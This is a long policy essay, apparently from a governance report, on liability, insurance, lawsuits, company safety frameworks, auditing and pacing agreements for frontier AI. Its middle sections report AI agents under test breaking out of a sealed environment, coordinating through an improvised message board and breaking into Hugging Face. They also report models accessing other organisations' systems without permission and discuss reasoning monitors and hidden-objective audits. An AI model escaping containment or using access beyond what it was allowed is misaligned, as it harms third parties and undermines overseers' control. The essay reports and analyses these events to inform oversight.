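A company that harms someone may have to pay damages under law that long predates AI. In negligence, the injured person must show that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. In product liability, the injured person usually claims that a product had a defective design or lacked a proper warning.

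The three state laws leave this older law in place. The Illinois statute gives individuals no right to sue over a violation, but it preserves every remedy they already have. A company's published safety framework could help people who sue, because a jury may see the company's failure to follow it as evidence of carelessness.

The American judge Learned Hand gave the best-known test of reasonable care in a 1947 case about a drifting barge. Under this test, a company should take a precaution if the precaution costs less than the probability of the harm multiplied by the size of the harm. If the precaution would only reduce the probability, the size of the harm is multiplied by that reduction instead.

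Suppose a developer could spend $40 million on further testing and a better classifier before releasing a model. This would reduce from 2% to 0.5% the chance that the model will enable a cyberattack that does $4 billion of damage.

| | Chance of attack | Expected damages |
|---|---|---|
| Without the precaution | 2% | $80 million |
| With the precaution | 0.5% | $20 million |
| Saving | 1.5 points | $60 million |

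The precaution costs $40 million and saves $60 million in expected damages, so a company that expects to pay for the harm will take it. No official has to know the classifier is possible. The company knows its own model best, and liability gives it a reason to use that knowledge.

The legal standard also affects how much AI the company deploys. Under negligence, a developer that takes reasonable care pays nothing for the accidents that still happen, which here have an expected cost of $20 million. Under strict liability, which applies to unusually dangerous activities such as blasting, it would pay for those accidents too and might decide that some releases were not worth the risk. Strict liability therefore influences how much a developer releases, which most safety rules do not, but it also discourages useful releases whose benefits go mainly to the public.

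### Where damages stop working

Now suppose the possible harm is $200 billion and the company could pay at most $20 billion before going bankrupt. The same $40 million precaution lowers the chance of disaster from 0.1% to 0.025%. That reduces the expected harm to society by $150 million, but it reduces the company's expected payments by only $15 million, because the company would never pay the other $180 billion. The company therefore skips a precaution worth almost four times its cost. Frontier developers are rich enough that this problem arises only with very large harms, but frontier-safety laws exist to prevent harms of that size.

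The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed adding punitive damages in smaller cases where the same conduct risked a disaster too large to compensate. A company would then pay for the larger risk while it still had money. But a jury would have to estimate the chance of something that has never happened, and American constitutional law usually limits punitive awards to less than ten times the compensation.

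Proving causation is a more ordinary obstacle. In the $4 billion example, the precaution stops being profitable if victims have less than a two-thirds chance of proving their case, since two thirds of $60 million is $40 million. The odds could easily be worse, because an attacker may use several models, including an open-weight one that leaves no records with its developer, and a model contributes to the harm only through the attacker's own choice.

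Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* describes a suit claiming that ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the mass shooting at Florida State University that killed the plaintiff's husband. Although the case involves a single user, she still has to connect the chatbot's answers to a crime that another person chose to commit. OpenAI has also raised a First Amendment defence. If a court accepts that a chatbot's answers are protected speech, such a suit could fail even with good evidence of causation.

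Delay also weakens the incentive. If the company expects to pay five years after the accident and discounts future money by 10% a year, a saving of $60 million is worth about $37 million today, slightly too little to justify the precaution. Executives who expect the next two years to determine who leads the industry may discount the future much more heavily.

Damages cannot undo a death or recall an open-weight model. They can still deter later developers, but a rule or order that takes effect before release does more for the people who would otherwise be harmed.

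Legislators can also remove liability. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a bill introduced in February, would have shielded a frontier developer from liability for critical harms it did not cause intentionally or recklessly, as long as it had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. In the example, the developer could publish both documents, skip the precaution and owe nothing unless a court found it reckless. Transparency would then replace liability instead of adding to it. The bill and the safety law Illinois enacted five months later would give developers opposite incentives.

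### What insurers are doing

An insurer that pays for AI accidents has reason to inspect a developer's safeguards and charge less for better ones. So far, though, large insurers have been more interested in limiting what they cover. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some policies, though AIG said it had no immediate plans to use its exclusion. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for much of the American insurance industry, offered insurers optional exclusions for generative AI from January 2026.

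Insurers can usually manage a large loss at one client, but ten thousand clients relying on the same faulty model could make claims in the same week, and insurers have little past data for pricing that risk. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of cover for AI risks, though one of the newspaper's sources thought that figure was much too high. Even $300 million would pay only 7.5% of the $4 billion loss in the example.

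A developer whose insurance excludes a risk still has an incentive to be careful, because it must pay claims with its own money until that money runs out. But the exclusion removes the insurer as a possible inspector and leaves some victims with nobody to pay them. A few specialist firms, including Armilla and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, now offer AI coverage and test systems before insuring them. Their customers are mostly businesses that use AI, and the sums insured are far smaller than the losses from a catastrophe caused by frontier AI.

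Legislators could make insurance compulsory for AI developers. American nuclear operators must buy private cover and contribute to a shared fund if the damage from an accident at any plant exceeds that cover, which gives each operator a reason to care how the others behave. But Congress capped the industry's total liability in return, and a similar cap for AI would again leave harm that no developer pays for.

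### What suits over chatbots and young people have changed

The strongest evidence that liability affects AI products comes from lawsuits by families who blame chatbots for their children's deaths. In 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, whose users talk to fictional companions, after her 14-year-old son killed himself. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the case proceed and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. In January 2026 the company agreed to settle this and several similar suits.

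By then Character.AI had changed its main product. In November 2025 it stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters. The change turned away customers whom competitors could still serve, so ordinary commercial motives do not explain it well.

OpenAI changed ChatGPT after the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had discussed suicide with the chatbot, sued the company in August 2025. About a month later it introduced parental controls, which let a parent set quiet hours, turn off some features and receive an alert if the system detects signs of acute distress. In October it reported that retraining its default model with advice from mental health clinicians had reduced unsatisfactory answers in such conversations by 65% to 80% in its own tests. In January 2026 it began estimating users' ages from their behaviour to give likely minors a more restricted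 version.

The retraining matters most for judging whether liability can steer development, because it changed a widely used model and not just the product around it. But it is hard to credit the lawsuits alone, because in the same months the Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into companion chatbots, senators heard testimony from bereaved parents, and California passed a law on such chatbots. The evidence that outside pressure changed these products is strong, but the evidence that the suits were the main cause is partial.

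These cases also suited the courts unusually well. Each had an identifiable victim, a single company and a written record of what the chatbot had said, and the remedies were cheap compared with training a model. A claim over a stolen weapon design or a failed power grid would have few of these advantages.

### Florida's case against OpenAI

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June 2026. On 28 September its attorney general, James Uthmeier, filed a motion with the circuit court in Highlands County. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) reports that the motion asks the court to stop OpenAI from developing new AI models without independent safety guardrails. Uthmeier argues that the company cannot properly regulate its own technology, according to *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (Walker and Lotz, 2026).

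The state also wants OpenAI to keep minors in Florida off ChatGPT, stop collecting data from children under 13 without parental consent and other safeguards, and stop misrepresenting how safe and accurate the product is. Other requests concern the chatbot's human-like manner, including its use of the first person and its tendency to prolong conversations.

As evidence of danger, the motion cites the break-in at Hugging Face, an attack on the software service RubyGems, attempted hacks of American government websites and an OpenAI agent's access to a statistics portal run by Australia's Medicare system. It also relies on OpenAI's own words. Altman had spoken in favour of slowing AI development, and the motion argues that the company has asked government to "tie them to the mast". Such statements by Altman and other executives also led chatbot subscribers to bring an antitrust suit.

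That phrase is clever but proves little, because a chief executive can want a rule that binds every company and still oppose an order that binds only one. If OpenAI alone had to stop, its researchers and customers could move to rivals that were free to continue, and the danger would continue there.

The case is at an early stage, and Florida is seeking a temporary injunction, an order that takes effect before a trial has established the facts. WLRN's *Uthmeier seeks halt to OpenAI development* (2026) reports that the case is in the state's 10th Judicial Circuit, a trial court whose orders a higher court can review. To win a temporary injunction in Florida, a party normally has to show that it will probably succeed at trial, that waiting would cause harm money cannot repair, and that the order serves the public interest. Courts can be more lenient about the harm requirement when a statute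 authorises the state to seek an injunction.

The requests about children and advertising fit that framework fairly well. They concern conduct towards people in Florida, a judge can state exactly what the company must stop doing, and consumer-protection cases routinely end in such orders. The requests about the chatbot's manner are weaker because they would regulate how it talks, so OpenAI could raise the First Amendment defence it is using in the shooting case.

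A halt to development is much harder to justify as a temporary order. OpenAI trains its models outside Florida, and training a model is not itself illegal, so the state would have to connect that training, and not only the sale of ChatGPT, to a violation of Florida law. Florida's court rules also require an injunction to describe the prohibited acts in reasonable detail, because a company that disobeys one can be held in contempt. "Independent safety guardrails" does not meet that requirement until someone specifies who is independent, what they must test and which result is good enough. The judge would have to write a safety standard that Congress, the Commerce Department and three state legislatures have all declined to write, using evidence from two opposing parties and without technical staff.

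Courts sometimes run complicated institutions, such as prisons and school systems, for years by appointing an expert monitor who reports to the judge. A Florida court could use that method on a smaller scale by ordering OpenAI to preserve records of incidents in which its agents escaped their limits, give them to an independent expert, and notify the court before it offers a new model to people in Florida. Such an order would not stop development, but it would be much easier to defend on appeal than one that did, and it could supply the incident reports that SB 53 failed to produce.

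## Company safety rules and outside auditors

In its motion, Florida asks a judge to decide when a model is safe enough to develop, which no American statute defines. Developers have had to decide this for themselves, and they set out their answers in their frontier safety frameworks. OpenAI's framework had its first expensive test in the summer of 2026.

### How a framework turns a test result into a decision

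In a safety framework, a company names a dangerous capability, sets a threshold for it and promises safeguards for any model that crosses the threshold. The company also assigns someone to decide whether the safeguards are good enough. OpenAI first published its version, the Preparedness Framework, in December 2023. It has a "High" level for hacking and a "Critical" level above that.

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes two ways a model can reach the Critical level. One is to find unknown flaws in many well-defended, critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help. The other is to plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when a user gives it only a broad goal. A Critical model needs stronger safeguards during development as well as before release, because it could do damage before any customer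 has used it.

A single score rarely shows whether a model has crossed a safety threshold. OpenAI's next major model, Astra, scored 100% on a benchmark for building attacks from known flaws. The company worried that the training data had included some of the answers, so it wrote a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Experts also tested Astra against a hardened browser and operating system. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model found new flaws in both and combined them into working attacks.

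An internal safety group reviews such evidence and makes a recommendation to OpenAI's executives, who decide under the oversight of a board committee. So the company sets the threshold, runs the tests, chooses the safeguards and judges the result. Words like "many" and "hardened" leave it a lot of room for interpretation. Since 2025 the framework has also let OpenAI relax its requirements if a rival releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards.

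### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of several models, with reduced safeguards, in an environment it had tried to seal off from the internet. Many of the tasks were so hard that none of its models had ever solved them. AI agents running mainly on an unreleased research model looked for the answers elsewhere. They reached the internet, shared discoveries through an improvised message board and broke into Hugging Face's systems, though no human had directed them to. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the episode a "warning shot".

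OpenAI was slow to understand what was happening. One internal team had noticed the message board and the forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not know how significant these findings were. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, three days before OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report that executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months earlier.

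OpenAI already had software that monitors a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but did not run it on these tests. The company estimates that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered most dangerous, but it had misjudged which work that was, and its framework did not correct the mistake.

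### What OpenAI stopped, and for how long

On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, a model not involved in the break-in, had reached Critical. It paused any internal work on the model that did not yet meet stricter security rules. The framework required OpenAI to slow development until the right safeguards were in place, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

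Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a larger interruption. After the break-in, the company had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reports that this was the first time OpenAI had paused any part of AI development over safety.

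Some of the new safeguards will keep costing money. Automated monitors now check all training and testing in which the more capable models use tools, and they need about 20% as much computing power as the work they monitor. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that the most serious kind of alert is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity, so a worried engineer doesn't have to persuade anyone to stop it.

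OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. On 1 September it concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold and, in the same announcement, that the safeguards were good enough for release. It planned to reserve the most advanced hacking abilities for a small group of testers at first. By mid-November GPT-6.2 Astra was among the strongest models available to the public.

In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of disguised requests for forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The company also built a test modelled on the break-in, in which a model could attack the surrounding systems instead of solving its task. Without its usual safeguards, Sol attempted the attack in 56% of runs and Astra in none. That looks like a real improvement, although OpenAI wrote the tests after seeing the failure they were meant to catch.

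### How much of this the framework caused

There is strong evidence that OpenAI changed how it developed its models. The pause cost money, won no customers, and came within weeks of the events the company gave as its reasons. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests the pause may be the first public case of a frontier developer slowing a model specifically because of its hacking abilities.

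There is only partial evidence that the framework caused the change. The evidence is strongest for the measures of 7 August, which OpenAI took within a day of concluding that it could not rule out Critical. But the company linked the two-week pause to the break-in, which would have pushed almost any developer to act. OpenAI was also facing Florida's lawsuit and losing senior safety staff. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, argued that more researchers would have left without a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*.

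California's SB 53 makes such frameworks binding on large developers, which gave OpenAI another reason to comply, but the law's fines are small compared with what the break-in cost. Experts told Fortune that the computing power used to investigate it probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. That estimate excludes the delays to research.

The threshold also took effect late. In July, AI safety experts were already treating the break-in as a sign of "critical" hacking ability, according to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*. OpenAI never gave that label to the research model mainly responsible, and Astra was the first model to receive it. The company could reply that its definition requires success against many hardened, critical systems, and that Hugging Face is not one. Even so, a model can break into another company's servers and remain below the top level, so the rating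 depends heavily on who interprets the definition.

Forlini describes the framework as a commitment to pause development once a model reaches Critical. Throughout August, OpenAI said only that it could not rule out that Astra had reached that level. By the time it applied the label, it had restarted the large run and approved the safeguards, so Astra was never officially a Critical model without approved safeguards. OpenAI deserves credit for taking precautions before it was certain, but a less careful company could use the same discretion to delay an unwelcome label until it no longer had any consequences.

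OpenAI is now rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. It has good reason to, since most of the text dates from 2023 and the break-in exposed a gap. But the company can also change its rules just as its models begin to reach the limits.

### The promise Anthropic withdrew

Anthropic made the best-known promise of this kind in its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, where it committed to pause training if its models' abilities exceeded what its safety measures could handle. In February 2026, it removed its unilateral commitments to pause.

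Anthropic's main reason for replacing its old promise was competition. It argued that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the world might end up less safe. It also said that one company might be unable to achieve the strongest safeguards alone, particularly security against hostile states. Tests had often failed to show clearly whether a model was over a threshold, and governments had not followed with rules of their own. In place of the promise, the company offered regular risk reports, outside review of some of them, and a public list of nonbinding safety goals.

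OpenAI's two-week pause in the summer is a small test of the argument about competition. The pause lasted about 7% of METR's long-run doubling time, and the company still had one of the strongest public models in November. A developer can evidently pause briefly on its own and stay competitive. But a year's pause would last almost two doublings, and Anthropic's argument is much stronger for a pause that long. Nobody knows in advance how long a safety problem will take to solve, so a promise limited to short pauses would lapse in the most serious cases.

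The two companies also responded differently to similar trouble. Anthropic reported four cases in which its models had accessed other organisations' systems without permission during tests. The company had accidentally given the models internet access, so they had not broken out of a sealed environment. In a 186-page report on 14 August, Anthropic argued that it would not need to pause if it followed the safeguards described there. OpenAI announced a pause four days later. Former OpenAI board member Helen Toner, quoted by Axios, argued that pacing means taking enough time to meet a reasonable safety standard rather than accepting a fixed delay. On that view, Anthropic could have been right not to pause, but outsiders would need to be able to check its safeguards.

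METR checked some of the claims in Anthropic's risk report. Five days after the review appeared, on 10 November, the company stated that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research, based on what it expected from future models. The timing suggests that METR's work may have hastened the admission, though Anthropic had already said that it might be about to cross the threshold.

Anthropic's 2023 promise required it to stop if a model crossed a threshold before the matching safeguards were ready. By November that requirement was gone. The threshold still had some value, since it gave METR a fixed standard to apply and made the company tell prospective investors where it stood. But it lost its power to halt development less than ten months before that power was needed. Anthropic was open about the change, and critics later cited it in a public statement against the company.

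The two cases suggest that a company may follow its own rule when the delay is short and a public failure has made inaction embarrassing. They give little reason to expect a developer to follow a rule if doing so could mean losing its place among the leaders.

### The accord of 29 September

Outside checks could make company rules more dependable, and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence promises some of these. The chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia signed it, along with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Elon Musk for xAI. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, though both have published frameworks of their own.

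The accord describes four layers of checks (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*) but originally gave no dates for them. On 3 December, the companies agreed to several deadlines at a meeting with the Super Intelligence Force, the administration's AI task force, led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines.

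| Layer | What it is supposed to do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Watch for dangerous abilities and misbehaviour during training and use | Plan by 31 December 2026, minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that the company fixes problems | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hire one by 31 December 2026 |
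| Independent board committee | Receive reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and oversee repairs | "Aim" to meet by 31 January 2027 |

If the companies meet the December deadline, they will have hired auditors within 93 days of signing. That is less than half the time it takes for the length of tasks AI can complete to double, at METR's long-run rate. Illinois's compulsory audits do not start until 2028. In the first layer, the companies also agreed to make sure that their models do not enter technical systems in unintended ways, which addresses what went wrong in July.

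The accord is much weaker on how audits are run and enforced. The companies choose their own auditors, and Stan notes that those auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The reports go to a committee of the company's own board, with no duty to publish them. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements and sets no penalty for a company that misses a date or ignores a finding. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing", according to Basu. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called it only "a start".

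The accord also fails to define who may act as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that two developers could meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality. One might hire a firm that had helped design the controls it was checking, or agree a scope so narrow that it left out the main risks. Customers could then mistake a favourable report on a few controls for an endorsement of the whole system. (Desai runs a company that sells such assessments and would benefit from stricter standards, but the gap is plain from the accord's own terms.)

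The December deadlines do not fill that gap, because a company can meet all of them by hiring a friendly audit firm on the last day and asking it to review very little.

### When factories chose their own auditors

The Indian state of Gujarat ran a similar system for factory pollution. From 1996 it required factories in its more polluting industries to have an outside auditor measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator to test an alternative and published the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

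The experiment covered 473 factories over two years. The researchers randomly selected about half for a new auditing system and left the rest under the old one. In the new system, they randomly assigned an auditor to each factory and paid auditors a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent engineers then repeated a random sample of the auditors' readings. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

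Engineers took check readings at factories under the old system too, so the researchers could compare the auditors' reports with the actual levels. The auditors reported that 7% of these factories exceeded the legal limit for airborne particles, when the real figure was 59%. Suspiciously many of their readings were just below the limit.

Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Firms that worked under both systems at once reported more honestly for the factories that had not hired them. The old system's main problem was therefore its incentives, and removing a few dishonest firms would not have solved it.

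The factories also cut their emissions by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread between factories, and most of the reduction came from the worst polluters. This result matters most for AI because it shows that changing who hires the auditor can change what companies do as well as what auditors write. Gujarat's regulator later adopted random assignment of auditors across the state.

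A simple model of an auditor's choice helps explain the result. Let *V* be the value of a client's future business and *d* the extra chance of losing that business after an honest but unwelcome report. Let *p* be the chance that someone detects a false report and *L* the auditor's loss if caught. An auditor that cares only about money reports honestly when *p* × *L* is greater than *d* × *V*.

Suppose a developer's future business is worth $10 million to an auditor, an honest report adds 50 percentage points to the chance of losing it, and being caught misreporting would cost the auditor $20 million. Honesty then pays only if the chance of detection is above 25%. If the developer has no say in who audits it next, an honest report no longer puts that business at risk, and any chance of detection is enough. In Gujarat, repeat measurements also raised the chance of detection. But the experiment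 introduced random assignment, central payment and repeat measurements together, so the effect of each alone is unknown.

### Who should appoint and pay AI auditors

The accord has the same flaw as Gujarat's old system, and the flaw is probably worse here. Gujarat had hundreds of factories, so an auditor that lost one client could find another. Auditors of frontier AI would have only a few possible clients, as would the private regulators that Hadfield and Clark propose.

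A better arrangement would have a public body such as CAISI keep a list of qualified auditors. Each developer would get one by lot for a fixed term. The developer could object to an auditor with a conflict of interest, such as a firm that had designed its controls or was negotiating for other work, but it could not choose the replacement. A random draw would also limit the government's influence. The Trump administration has been in open conflict with Anthropic, and an official who could pick the company's auditor might choose a hostile one.

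The companies should still pay for audits, since the risks come from their products. They could do so through a common fund that pays each auditor a fee agreed before the work begins. Unpaid reviews solve only part of the problem. In METR's unpaid assessment of Anthropic, the company still controlled access and could remove evidence from the published version. An auditor's right to see evidence and publish its conclusions therefore has to be settled before anyone knows those conclusions.

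AI test results are harder to check by repetition than measurements of smoke. Two competent engineers who measure smoke from the same chimney should get similar numbers, but the result of an AI test depends on how hard the tester tries to draw out the model's abilities. A second team could repeat a weak test exactly and get the same misleading result. To check the result properly, the team would need the exact version of the model, the original records, and the freedom to try other methods.

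Gujarat's auditors could measure pollution accurately when they had a reason to. AI auditors may be honest and still miss a problem, and better incentives will not fix that. One way to measure their skill is to plant a problem and see who finds it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to discover what was wrong. Three teams succeeded. The fourth, which could query the model but had no access to its weights or training data, failed. A licensing body could use such exercises to decide which auditors belong on the list. The results also suggest that an auditor limited to the public version of a model may miss important problems.

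Random assignment might give a developer the least able firm on the list, and regular rotation would mean that auditors keep leaving just as they come to understand a company's systems. Terms of two or three years would reduce the rotation problem. To address the risk of a weak firm, the fund could pay for a team that combines people who understand model behaviour with people who know how to examine a company's controls, since Desai observes that the two groups tend to have different training.

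Finally, someone with the power to act on the report has to read it. Gujarat's factories had reason to cut pollution because the auditors' readings went to a regulator that could fine them or shut them down. Under the accord, the report goes to the board of the audited company. That may still do some good, because directors who ignored a written warning would be in a weak position in a later lawsuit. But it relies on directors to interrupt plans they approved. Without any new law, the six companies could instead send the full reports to CAISI and publish a summary of what the auditor examined, what it found and what the company removed.

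## Agreements among rivals to slow down

Anthropic dropped its promise to pause largely because it expected rivals to carry on without it. A pacing agreement, in which rival developers or countries slow frontier AI together, would remove that reason. But each party could gain by breaking the agreement in secret, so its success depends on whether the others would find out and what they could do about it.

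### The slowdown game

Suppose two developers each decide whether to slow down or race. If both slow down, they keep their customers and have time to make their models safer, which is worth 30 to each on an arbitrary scale. If both race, they take more risks without getting ahead of each other, and each gets 10. If only one races, it takes most of the market and gets 40, while the other gets nothing.

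| A developer's choice | Its result if the rival slows | Its result if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | 30 | 0 |
| Race | 40 | 10 |

A developer gets 10 more by racing than by slowing down, whatever its rival does. Both therefore race and get 10 each, although they could have had 30 each if both had slowed down. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* applied the name to the AI companies in the summer of 2026. A promise to slow down does not help by itself, because it does not change what the developers get in any of the four possible outcomes.

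Inspections backed by a penalty do change the results. An agreement holds when the gain from cheating is less than the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty. Here cheating raises the payoff from 30 to 40, a gain of 10, so if the penalty is 40, the chance of detection has to be above 25%.

A government could impose such a penalty on a company by fining it or cutting off its chips. No court can do that to the United States or China, so the main penalty for a country is that the other side starts racing again. The cheater's result then falls from 30 to 10, a loss of 20 per round, so losing the agreement for two rounds is a penalty of 40.

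Small changes in the situation make a large difference to how good the inspectors have to be.

| Situation | Gain | Penalty | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic case | 10 | 40 | Above 25% |
| Inspectors catch a cheater before it benefits | 10 | 40 | Above 20% |
| Inspectors wrongly accuse an honest developer 5% of the time | 10 | 40 | Above 30% |
| A cheater overtakes several rivals at once | 20 | 40 | Above 50% |
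| A cheater expects a decisive lead | 100 | 40 | No chance is high enough |

Early detection helps deter cheating because the cheater loses its gain as well as paying the penalty. False accusations weaken deterrence because they also penalize developers that comply. With a 5% chance of a false accusation and a penalty of 40, a developer that keeps its word still expects to lose 2, which makes cheating look less bad by comparison.

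More players make an agreement harder to keep, both because a cheater has more rivals to overtake and because inspectors have more developers to watch. A team that catches 60% of cheating among two developers might catch only 20% among six. Secrecy also makes cheating harder to detect. If a developer can cut the chance of detection to 10% by moving its work to a hidden data centre, the penalty needed to deter cheating rises from 40 to more than 100.

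The belief that the first company to automate AI research will stay ahead for good does the most to undermine agreements to slow down. If a developer values that lead at 100, a penalty of 40 will not deter it even when detection is certain, and a winner with such a lead might be able to ignore the penalty anyway.

Fear of the technology makes an agreement easier to keep. Suppose a developer thinks that racing while its rival slows would add a 15% chance of a disaster in which it would lose 100. Its expected loss of 15 is greater than its gain of 10 from racing, so it will keep the agreement even without a penalty. It will still want inspections, because slowing down would do little to reduce the danger if its rival raced. Much of the disagreement about pacing agreements is about which of these beliefs the people in charge hold, and they may hold both.

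### The calls of June 2026

On 4 June 2026 Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a mechanism to pause frontier development worldwide, according to Axios. Its *When AI builds itself* argues that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause such development so that safety research and public institutions can catch up. Anthropic was most worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their own successors. The company reported that Claude had written more than 80% of the code added to its systems in May.

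Anthropic expected to slow down or pause only if other developers at or near the frontier did the same and everyone could verify it. It argued that a pause by one company would change who was in front without starting the wider discussion that the world needed.

Two days earlier, OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) had taken a different position, arguing that elected governments, rather than companies, should decide how fast AI develops. It asked Congress to require government testing of the most capable models, though the testers could not block a release. On 8 June, OpenAI's chief executive and chief scientist moved closer to Anthropic's position. Their *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026) proposed an international organisation that could coordinate action among the leading developers, including a slowdown when necessary.

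These positions are easier to reconcile than the companies' rivalry suggests. Anthropic described what a pause would require, and OpenAI described who should have the authority to order one. Neither company specified a capability level at which it wanted development to slow.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, employees of the leading companies published a short statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to back international work on technical tools and institutions that could "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise it, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

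A copy of the list saved that day in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, later counted 1,324. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei; the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao; and Google DeepMind's head of safety and alignment, Anca Dragan.

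Support varied widely between companies. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quotes an early count that compared signatures with staff numbers on LinkedIn. About 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. Musk's xAI was notably absent. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement as companies, and Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape its wording.

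The signatories wanted the ability to pause later, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them and said "they don't want a pause". They did not define pace, choose a trigger or describe the tools.

That vagueness let people with different views sign. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he preferred having a plan to panicking in a crisis. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted the companies to design the mechanisms themselves before the government stepped in. The statement is therefore good evidence that people inside the companies worry about speed, but weak evidence that they would accept any particular agreement.

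### The lawmakers' proposal

On 3 September Bores and colleagues, the sponsors of the three state frontier-safety laws, asked the companies to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately, without waiting for a government. The companies would negotiate it together, and outsiders would verify that they kept to it.

The lawmakers' framework went further than "Pacing the Frontier" because it called for coordination to begin immediately and continue until progress on safety had demonstrably overtaken the race for capability. But nobody has a common unit for measuring the two, so a company could claim that safety was ahead whenever it wanted to speed up. The lawmakers also did not mention a penalty, and without one their framework would not change the incentives in the slowdown game.

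Six days later OpenAI also called for companies to begin without the government. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, wanted the leading developers to work on voluntary standards straight away. He also asked for shared rules on when development should slow or stop. In June, the company had stressed that such decisions belonged to governments.

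### Three suspicions

Some critics see these calls as a way to put off action. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) lists among the early reactions the complaint that the statement's signatories were asking Washington to stop work that their employers could stop themselves. Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), welcomed the statement but called it "softpedaling". He would have asked for the option to stop before automated research got out of control.

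The companies can reply that in the slowdown game, a developer that stops while its rival continues gets nothing. OpenAI's summer pause suggests that stopping alone is less of a disadvantage when the delay lasts only a few weeks.

Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that Alex Bores, one of the lawmakers behind the September letter, compared the companies' words with their lobbying, pointing to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat mandatory audits in Massachusetts and other states. That same week, Lehane said OpenAI had supported the audits in a Massachusetts bill. The company may have changed its mind or objected only to certain drafts, and its written comments to legislators would show which.

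Others suspect that Anthropic's call for a pause was self-interested. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) points out that Anthropic had reportedly filed to sell shares at a valuation near $1 trillion days before the call. Warning that a product may soon build its own successors also advertises the product's power, and a pause could keep smaller rivals from catching up. But a company about to sell shares does not usually tell investors that it might stop developing its main product.

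Anthropic's motives matter less than the terms it would accept. Its offer requires it to give up nothing until somebody builds the systems to verify a pause. If it later rejected inspectors, or insisted on a rule for restarting development that protected its lead, the evidence that it was acting out of self-interest would be much stronger.

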